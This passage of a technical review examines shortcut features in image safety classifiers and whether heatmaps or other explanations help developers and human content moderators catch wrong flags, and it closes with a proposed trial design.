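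Comparisons are fairer when the images differ only in the attribute of interest. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) approached this with generated pictures, though it studied reward models, which score how good a generated picture is, rather than safety classifiers. The prompts specified a person's race and gender along with an ordinary activity, such as holding a cellphone. The researchers then adjusted the generator's random starting noise to raise the reward. When they used the reward model PickScore, the share of images that a separate classifier labeled as not safe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

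The classifier used for this measurement could exaggerate the difference if it has the bias that Leu and colleagues found. Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured what share of each visible person was bare skin, and this share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The second measure makes the finding much more credible. Anyone who uses one classifier to audit another needs a similar check.

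### Planting a shortcut on purpose

In the cases above, nobody knew for certain which features the classifiers relied on. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the shortcuts themselves. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays, and recognize dog breeds. For some networks, they added a signal to the training images of one class, such as a hospital tag on every X-ray of a child before puberty. The other signals were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

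A network counted as "spurious" if adding the signal moved more than 85 percent of other images into the chosen class, and as "normal" if none of the three signals did so for more than 10 percent. The researchers then compared the two kinds of network's maps with SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. They used three main measures:

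- **Known signal detection** compares the spurious network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High values are good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the maps that the spurious and normal networks produce for images without the signal. High values are bad, because a developer who doesn't know about the signal would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm** compares the two networks' maps of images that do contain the signal. High values are bad, because the normal network's map would then look as though the network relied on the signal. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal one.

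The table gives the results for the hospital tag in the bone age task.

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

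All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network didn't. Guided backpropagation was the best at highlighting a tag the network used, but also the most prone to highlighting one it ignored. This makes sense because the method behaves like an edge detector, and a tag has sharp edges whatever the network has learned. In the dog breed task, the input gradient's map was closer to the ideal for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). Someone who sees a bright tag in such a map can't tell which network produced it.

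The blurred background was even harder to detect. None of the methods reliably showed that a network depended on it, even when the researchers knew what to look for. The closest equivalents for safety classifiers are probably properties such as a painterly style, which can affect a score but is not an object that a map could outline.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that maps don't reveal an unknown signal, but the values they report are weaker evidence for this than the paper suggests. On their scale, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two networks' maps looked only weakly alike, so there was a visible difference. The values don't show whether the signal caused it. Two normal networks trained separately may also produce different maps, so the similarity between those maps would be a useful baseline.

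The researchers also tested two kinds of explanation that aren't heatmaps. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when tested for them, but not the blur, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps did. It gave no warning if the user tested only other concepts. The second method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. More of the top-ranked images contained the signal when the network relied on it, but a user still had to know which test image to start from.

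Developers should form a hypothesis before using maps. A developer who suspects red stains should collect images with red stains and map the unsafe score for those. The cause for concern measure assumes that the developer sees only images without the signal. Moderation has an advantage over the X-ray task here, since images flagged because of a shortcut contain it and end up in the review queue. Overturned flags are therefore a much better place to look than a random sample. The false alarms remain a problem, so the next step is to add or remove the suspected feature and measure the change in score.

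### What 200 people made of the explanations

The same paper reports a study in which 200 people rated dog breed classifiers by how likely they were to recommend each one for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Only some received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

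| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that saw both TCAV results and a warning clearly rejected the spurious model. People who saw a heatmap and a warning gave a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale.

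On a more favorable reading of the results, the SmoothGrad maps may have made people somewhat suspicious of the spurious model without giving them enough reason to reject it. Among people without a warning, the map lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference, and left the normal model at 4. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, because people who had a warning and no explanation rated the normal model 3 and the spurious model 4, the reverse of the correct order.

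### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than these results suggest. They replaced the human viewer with a small classifier trained to tell from an explanation whether the network behind it relied on a planted signal. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. They then trained the small classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind. The Explainer Divergence Score is the share of explanations that the small classifier assigns to the right kind of network, so guessing would score 0.5.

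They first tested the older measures on a toy task, telling hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the planted signal. They compared artificial heatmaps that were ideal with ones that were random noise. Known signal detection gave the ideal maps 1.000 and the noise 0.965, so a method that produced pure noise would have scored almost as well as an ideal one. The new score gave them 0.823 and 0.512. This is a serious objection to reading SSIM values on their own, but it doesn't affect the human study.

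The next table gives results for real maps, made with Integrated Gradients for networks that classify simple shapes. "Clean images" don't contain the signal and belong to classes that were never paired with it.

| Planted signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, clean images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
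| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The results for clean images in 3dshapes are the most surprising. A person could see no sign of a shortcut in these maps, yet the small classifier was almost always right. Learning the shortcut had apparently also changed how the networks processed unrelated images.

Cardozo and colleagues present this as evidence that explanations can help to detect unknown signals, but the small classifier had learned from 70 other networks with the same planted signal. A developer looking for a shortcut that nobody has thought of has no such examples. Training 200 copies of a guard model would also take far more compute than training 200 networks on simple shapes.

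The two papers are therefore compatible. A person looking at a few heatmaps will often miss an unfamiliar shortcut, but the maps may still contain traces of it that software could find. A developer could use this approach to screen new versions of a model for shortcuts found in earlier ones. The approach would need testing on realistic images, since the scores for the same signals differed a lot even between these two simple datasets.

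### Shortcuts in the test data

Recent audits have also looked for shortcuts in safety benchmarks. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined five datasets that pair images with requests to a VLM. They first tested a very simple model that sees only coarse color statistics from a grid laid over the image. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random unsafe item higher than a random safe one, was 0.989 on VLGuard and 1.000 on MMSafeAware.

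These color statistics can't represent what a picture shows in any useful detail, so the safe and unsafe images in those collections must differ in some overall way, perhaps because they came from different sources. A guard could do well on such a benchmark by learning the same difference. A heatmap would be a poor way to discover this, since the evidence would be spread over the whole image. The audit shows only that the benchmark couldn't reveal this shortcut, not that any particular guard uses it.

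Two of the other collections passed the color test, with values near 0.59, but had a subtler fault. The correct answer should have depended on both the image and the request, yet a model given only a VLM's internal representation of the image still reached between 0.88 and 0.90 on images it hadn't seen.

Removing one shortcut can create another. Zhang and colleagues paired each of 198 images with one harmless and one harmful request, so that a model could no longer get the answer from the image alone. However, it could now get the answer from the wording of the request, and a model given the request with a plain gray picture reached 0.96. They then built groups of four by combining two scenes with two requests. For example, a photograph shows either fresh or spoiled food, and the user wants either a description of the dish or help serving it. Only serving the spoiled food is unsafe. A rule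 that uses just the image or just the request can rank the unsafe combination first in at most half of the groups. Simple models that read the internal states of two VLMs ranked it first in 96 and 93 percent of groups.

That result shows that the information was available inside the VLMs, but not that their verdicts depend on it. A guard can have the information it needs and still follow a misleading cue. *SAVeS* (2026) reports that simple visual and textual cues can change VLMs' safety behavior even when the scene's content stays the same.

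### Repairing the training data

Developers usually fix a shortcut by changing the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Clarifai recommended this for red lips and navels. But adding more examples doesn't always work. Riccio and colleagues continued training their three classifiers on art from WikiArt and on pornography. Afterwards, all three correctly classified more than 95 percent of held-out images from both sources. But on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had removed, the share they passed as safe settled around 60 percent. For Private Detector, it fell from 78.5 to 57.9 percent. The classifiers had learned to recognize the art in the training data, but this didn't carry over to newer work, much of it photographic.

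OpenAI's classifier for sexual content in DALL·E 3 images is an example of a more careful design. It consists of a frozen CLIP encoder and a small scoring model. An early version often missed images in which only a small area was offensive. OpenAI therefore created training images whose offensive content was confined to one region:

1. Collect 100,000 sexual and 100,000 non-sexual images, favoring those that an existing classifier scores with confidence.
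2. In each non-sexual image, pick a random region covering 20 percent of the area.
3. Fill the region with a sexual image and label the result unsafe.
4. Make a second copy, fill the same region with another non-sexual image, and label the result safe.

Without the last step, every image with a pasted rectangle would be unsafe. The classifier could then learn to detect the rectangle's edges as a new shortcut. With the safe copies included, the edges appear equally often under both labels, so the classifier has to use what is inside the rectangle.

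OpenAI tested each change on 64 difficult unsafe images, many of which had small offensive regions.

| Version | Share detected | Images detected |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned classifier, original labels | 10.9% | 7 of 64 |
| Labels corrected with another company's classifier | 37.5% | 24 of 64 |
| More corrected data | 48.4% | 31 of 64 |
| Pasted images added | 64.1% | 41 of 64 |
| Three crops of each image | 78.1% | 50 of 64 |

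The pasted images added ten detections, while the false positive rate on a separate test went from 10.6 to 10.4 percent. Correcting the labels had helped more. The original labels came from the text prompts, and a prompt that looked unsafe could still produce a harmless picture.

The final gain came from how OpenAI ran the classifier. Earlier versions scored only the center of a non-square image. The last version scores three overlapping or adjacent crops and keeps the highest score, so it covers more of the image. Taking the highest of several scores would normally increase false positives, but the reported rate didn't change, possibly because the test images were square, which would make all three crops the same.

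The pasting method controls for edges, but the two kinds of patch can still differ in other ways. If most of the sexual images show women and most of the non-sexual ones don't, a small picture of a woman remains a good predictor of the unsafe label. Choosing images by an existing classifier's score could make this worse, because if that classifier gives harmless pictures of women high scores, fewer of them will end up in the safe set. A better control would be to paste safe pictures of people as often as sexual ones.

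Image editors now make closer matches possible. *SafetyPairs* (2025) changes only the feature that matters to the policy, such as an insulting gesture. Its benchmark has more than 3,020 images in nine categories, and adding such pairs to the training data helped small guard models learn from fewer examples. Because both versions share the same background, people and style, none of these can predict the label. But if the safe version is always the edited one, a guard could learn to recognize traces of the editor, just as it could have learned OpenAI's pasted edges. The same kind of control should work here, which would mean also editing something irrelevant in the unsafe version.

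## Whether region-level explanations help human reviewers

Maps can help developers look for shortcut features, but reviewers have to judge individual flags. Whether a map helps them depends on whether the platform wants them to make more correct decisions overall, catch more of the classifier's mistakes, work faster, trust the classifier only when it is right, or see less disturbing content. The same map can improve some of these outcomes and worsen others.

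### A queue of 1,000 flags

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 images and 100 of the flags are wrong. Reviewers either uphold a flag or clear the image. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags that reviewers clear, of 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Violations that reviewers wrongly clear, of 900 | 45 | 27 |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 60 + 855 = 915 | 50 + 873 = 923 |
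| Accuracy | 91.5% | 92.3% |

With the map, reviewers are more accurate overall but miss ten more of the classifier's errors, so ten more acceptable pictures stay down. A platform that tracked only accuracy would count the map as a success. Accuracy is a weak measure here because a reviewer who upheld every flag without looking would score 90 percent.

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they choose one answer. The first is

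d′ = z(share of wrong flags cleared) − z(share of violations cleared),

where z turns a share into the matching point on a normal curve. In this example d′ is 1.90 without the map and 1.88 with it. Reviewers are no better at telling right flags from wrong ones, only more willing to uphold them.

That willingness raises accuracy only because most of the flags are right. If q is the share of flags that are wrong, accuracy changes by 0.02(1 − q) − 0.10q, which is positive only when q is below one sixth. On Bluesky, 93 percent of Shieldstral's flags were wrong. If reviewers behaved the same way there, their accuracy would fall from about 62 to 53 percent.

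In this example, reviewers' trust also matches the classifier's reliability less well with the map. Without the map, reviewers uphold 95 percent of correct flags and 40 percent of wrong ones, a gap of 55 points. With it, they uphold 97 percent of correct flags and 50 percent of wrong ones, a gap of 47 points.

Review speed needs to be measured separately. *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* (2026) presents a model that marks the suspicious part of a short video, and uses the length of the marked clip to estimate how much time reviewers save. But reviewers might still watch the full videos, which average 106 seconds, and sometimes they would have good reason to. In 34 percent of the errors that the researchers sampled, the model had missed an event, such as a QR code that appeared for less than a second.

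### What 68 user studies found

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, another name for attribution maps. Of these, 47 compared performance with and without a map. Maps improved performance in 26 of the 47, made no difference in 33, and made performance worse in 14. The counts add up to more than 47 because the same study could find a benefit in one condition and no effect in another.

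These counts don't reflect effect sizes, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis. Most participants were laypeople looking at everyday pictures. The specialist material came from medicine, sonar and chess, so the review is indirect evidence about moderation.

How much maps helped depended heavily on the task. Among tasks where people judged the AI, such as predicting its output or looking for a bias, maps helped most consistently with finding biases. Even so, people who saw them in the 200-person shortcut study didn't firmly reject the flawed model. Maps rarely helped people judge the image itself, for example by identifying a bird species, whether the images were easy or hard, and some of the apparent benefits on these tasks came from comparisons with random guessing.

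Training was an exception. People who received maps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories did better on a later test. Maps might therefore help a platform more in training new moderators than in live review.

The effect of the maps also depended on whether the AI was right. When people judged the AI, maps tended to help with its wrong predictions, but when they judged the image, maps helped only when the AI's prediction was right. In a medical study by Sayres and colleagues (2019), as Müller reports, maps improved diagnosis when the disease was present but led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images. A wrongly flagged image is like a normal scan, so this result is discouraging for the use of maps to help moderators overturn wrong flags.

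Moderation doesn't clearly belong to either group, though. Müller counted accepting or rejecting an AI's label as judging the AI, and deciding whether a word matched a picture as judging the image, but acknowledged that the two tasks have the same structure. Reviewers might therefore use a map differently if asked "Did the classifier have a good reason to flag this?" instead of "Does this image break the policy?"

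Several studies found that maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. When a map highlights an informative part of the picture, people tend to infer that the AI is right. Under a policy that exempts kitchen tools, for example, a heatmap centered on the knife in the kitchen photograph would look like a good reason to uphold a wrong flag. Cau and colleagues (2023) found that maps made people agree more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones.

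Better maps didn't reliably improve people's performance. Even major distortions to the maps usually had little effect, perhaps because many of the tasks didn't require the information a map provides.

Müller concludes that maps are most useful when success depends on knowing where something is. Research on visual inspection supports this, since correct highlights consistently helped people find targets, but wrong highlights made them miss real targets and report false ones. In a quality control experiment with simulated explanations, people did worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanation.

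Searching a crowded photograph for a small pistol is a task of this kind, but judging the border meme isn't, because the reviewer can already see the people and the caption and has to work out what they mean together. Maps in the reviewed studies also worked better when combined with information about what the AI had recognized in the highlighted area.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether saliency maps teach people how a classifier behaves. Sixty-four people with technical backgrounds predicted whether an image network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, participants saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results. The network had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three, and reported an animal that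 wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were judging.

People with maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for people without them (p = 0.045). The gain is small, and both groups did worse than someone who always answered "yes". That person would have scored 71 percent, because the network classified ten of the 14 photographs as containing the animal.

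Participants predicted correctly 79.4 percent of the time when the network had correctly found the animal, but only 46.9 percent of the time for its false positives and 36.7 percent for its misses. These figures combine people with and without maps, so they don't show that maps help people predict a classifier's successes but not its errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues also warn that their design can't support conclusions about each type of result, because they didn't fully balance the order of the tasks and included no photographs in which the network correctly reported that the animal was absent.

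People overestimated the network, expecting it to be right in 67.3 percent of cases when it was right in 42.9 percent. Moderators with similar expectations would uphold too many wrong flags.

Maps also changed which features people noticed. Participants listed what they thought the network responded to. On average, 83.9 percent of the features listed by people with maps were things a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6 percent for people without maps. People with maps mentioned color and background less often. If a safety classifier responds to a painterly style or a grid layout, a map could draw a reviewer's attention away from the real cause.

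### Evidence from text moderation

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, ran a text-based experiment with 480 crowdworkers. Each worker read 48 Wikipedia comments and estimated how many other people had called each one toxic, choosing one of four bands from a small minority to a large majority. Some workers also saw a model's prediction, highlighted words, or both. The researchers included many comments that the model had misjudged so that workers would have many errors to catch. The model chose the right band only 37.5 percent of the time.

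| Help provided | Correct | Toxicity underestimated | Toxicity overestimated | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Highlights alone didn't significantly change accuracy, but they made people more lenient, significantly increasing underestimates and reducing overestimates. The flagged queue also had a shift between two kinds of error that didn't show in the overall score, but it went in the opposite direction.

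Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. The model also highlighted little or nothing in about half of the comments, which people may have taken as a sign that a comment was fine. Heatmaps of flagged images always have a brightest point, so they could easily push reviewers towards judging an image harmful.

Seeing the model's prediction raised people's agreement with it from 43.2 to 53.5 percent, even though the model was usually wrong. Adding highlights left agreement at 53.3 percent. The only clear benefit of the highlights was that they removed the delay the prediction had caused.

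Written reasons have helped reviewers somewhat more. In *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), 454 crowdworkers moderated 30 text posts: ten easy, ten subtly toxic, and ten that looked toxic but weren't. Experts wrote explanations that described the stereotype a post implied, or why an offensive-looking post was harmless. These explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on the posts that only looked toxic. The second gain is more relevant to wrong flags.

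Zhang and colleagues report that explanations written by GPT-3.5 raised workers' accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by 2.4 points. That figure is doubtful because they also report that workers with these explanations were 7.7 points less accurate than workers with expert ones, which would make them slightly less accurate than workers with no explanation. Only 60 percent of the GPT-3.5 explanations for these posts were correct. When workers read an explanation of why a toxic post was harmless, 39.8 percent judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of workers with no explanation.

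The explanations also added four to five seconds to a typical decision, which took about 11 seconds without them. Naming only the group a post targeted slowed people by about four seconds too, and did not improve accuracy. This is a reason to doubt that a box around the target of a hateful meme would be enough.

The best evidence on professional moderators comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), which studied 25 experienced Snapchat moderators reviewing text posts. Each moderator judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with phrases labelled, for example, as the target of an attack or a dehumanizing comparison.

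The labelled phrases saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent of the average decision time of 18.14 seconds. Over 800 posts, that comes to about 18 minutes out of four hours. The generic policy rule made no difference. With the labelled phrases, 36 percent of the moderators became significantly faster and 12 percent became slower.

Accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind of explanation, even on harmless posts or posts with wrong explanations. One post in ten was harmless, which matches the share of wrong flags in the invented queue, so the result is some evidence that labelled regions can save time without making moderators miss more errors. But people had written most of the explanations, and 80 percent of the posts had correct ones, while the best available model for producing them had an F1 of only 53 percent. Calabrese and colleagues also kept the simulated errors subtle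 because they worried that obvious ones would lead moderators to ignore the explanations.

Explanations may be more useful when people set rules for a whole queue. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), 240 crowdworkers chose keywords for which they would trust a model to detect toxic text. Explanations helped them find good rules more efficiently. An image platform could try a similar rule, such as sending every nudity flag whose map centers on food to a human reviewer.

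Another option is to change the kind of advice. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people who reported illegal content with help from language models. It tested Evaluative AI, which usually means presenting evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. This helped people make better decisions when the AI made some kinds of errors, but when the AI treated too much content as illegal, people removed too much with either kind of advice. For images, the equivalent would be a signed map that also shows which regions lowered the score, and it would need its own test on wrongly flagged images.

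### Pointing reviewers to part of a video or image

The closest study to an image moderation trial is *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which gave Google's own moderators hints about where a video might contain violations. The first version showed a line graph under the video, with peaks where a model predicted a violation. The second marked specific segments, which moderators could accept or reject. Two regular moderators reviewed each video, and the researchers compared their decisions with those of a more experienced reviewer.

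The table shows relative changes for videos sampled from live traffic. Precision and recall here describe the moderators' verdicts, not the model's hints.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph, compared with no hints | +9.8% | +1.4% | 3,456 |
| Marked segments added, compared with line graph only | +10.0% | +5.6% | 2,914 |

Both measures rose, which suggests that moderators got better at telling violations from acceptable videos. If the hints had only made them more willing to find violations, precision would probably have fallen. The line graph also cut review time by 14 percent for violating videos longer than ten minutes and by 20 percent for those longer than 30 minutes.

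Moderators accepted 35 percent of the suggested segments, close to the 40 percent precision the researchers had tuned the model for. Deodhar and colleagues take this as a sign that moderators were checking the suggestions, but it is weak evidence because moderators could accept the right number of segments and still choose the wrong ones. More convincingly, 56 percent of the segments that moderators submitted didn't overlap with any suggestion.

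The study doesn't show whether the benefit came from the locations, because no group saw flags without them. Some of the benefit may have come from learning that the model suspected a particular violation. The paper also describes the experienced reviewers as looking beyond the hints, which suggests that they saw the hints too. If so, the shared hints could have made the two groups agree more. The time savings may not carry over to images, because finding a few seconds in a half-hour video is much harder than looking over a photograph.

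A different kind of cue marks where the model is likely to be wrong. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 120 people to correct a model's boxes on driving photographs with or without such a cue. The cue colored each edge of a box from blue to red according to the model's uncertainty about that edge's position. The average IoU with carefully redrawn boxes was 89.0 percent with the cue and 88.3 percent without it, and the average time per image was 24.8 seconds with the cue and 26.7 seconds without it.

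The gains were small, and the overall time saving wasn't significant in a stricter analysis. The cue had a clearer effect on which boxes people adjusted. Without it, they mostly adjusted boxes the model was already sure about, but with it they changed more of the uncertain ones. In content moderation, a similar display could mark a region as doubtful when small changes to it move the score across the threshold. Unlike an ordinary heatmap, this would give reviewers a reason to question the flag.

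### Blurring to protect moderators

Most research on reducing moderators' exposure to disturbing content is about blurring or restyling the whole image. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018) proposed showing moderators only as much detail as they need for a correct decision, and outlined an experiment with blurred and unblurred images.

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarizes later studies. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) found that blurring images or turning them gray led to more positive emotional responses without harming moderation performance. Das and colleagues let moderators reveal parts of a blurred image when they needed to, which reduced distress further. Lee and colleagues (2024) tried similar effects on videos. Accuracy stayed close to normal with blurring and grayscale, and participants considered a cartoon effect a good way to reduce negative emotions.

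*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) argues that blurring often hides information moderators need to understand a picture. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) notes that blurred images had usability problems in earlier research.

The search algorithms described earlier can select the suspicious region for blurring, but blurring only that region may hide the detail that shows the flag is wrong. If software blurs the tomato sauce in a picture flagged as violent, the reviewer can't see that it is sauce. Turning the picture gray would remove the color, another useful clue. Letting reviewers unblur the region solves this, but they lose some of the protection each time they do it.

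A tool may also make moderators feel protected without reducing the harm to them. Park and colleagues tested a text-based equivalent with 80 people who played moderators. Their system hid the targets of hateful comments and softened the insults, and one group could click to see the original words. Accuracy stayed between 75 and 80 percent in every group, and participants described the system in interviews as a buffer. But they reported no less fatigue or negative emotion than the control group. The study covered only one session, so it can't show the effects over months of work, but the result is a good reason to measure wellbeing directly instead of relying on whether moderators like a tool.

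### A trial with image moderators

A limited search turned up no trial in which professional image moderators reviewed flags with and without a map. It didn't cover deepfake review, where similar experiments may exist. A useful trial would randomly assign moderators to four groups, all of which see the same flags:

- The first group sees the image, the flag and the policy rule.
- The second also sees a map that has passed masking tests.
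- The third sees a decoy map, which highlights whatever a person would expect to be the problem.
- The fourth sees a box with a label that links it to the policy, such as "visible blade".

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of seeing the location, because both groups know what the image was flagged for. The decoy would show how much of that effect comes from a map looking convincing. If moderators upheld as many wrong flags with the tested map as with the decoy, the tested map's faithfulness would have done little to reduce over-reliance.

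A separate panel should judge the images without seeing the flags or the maps, to establish which flags are right. The wrong flags should include some caused by shortcut features, such as sauce that looks like blood, and some caused by policy mistakes, such as flagging a revolver in a museum. A map might help reviewers notice the first kind of error but make them more likely to uphold the second.

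The trial would need to be fairly large because wrong flags are the minority. For a standard test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of wrong flags in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting the drop from 60 to 50 percent in the invented queue requires an n of about 384. If one flag in ten is wrong, each group has to review about 3,840 images, which takes roughly 19 hours at the Snapchat moderators' pace of 18 seconds per decision. The formula treats every decision as independent, so a real trial would need more decisions, but a large platform could easily run one.

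Adding wrong flags would make the trial cheaper, but it could also make moderators unusually suspicious, a problem Carton and colleagues acknowledge in their experiment. Keeping the normal share of wrong flags would be safer, as would reporting separately how often moderators clear wrong flags, how often they wrongly clear violations, and how long they take to decide. A second stage could blur the marked region in half of the images and record how often moderators reveal it, how long disturbing content stays on screen, and how moderators feel after several weeks.
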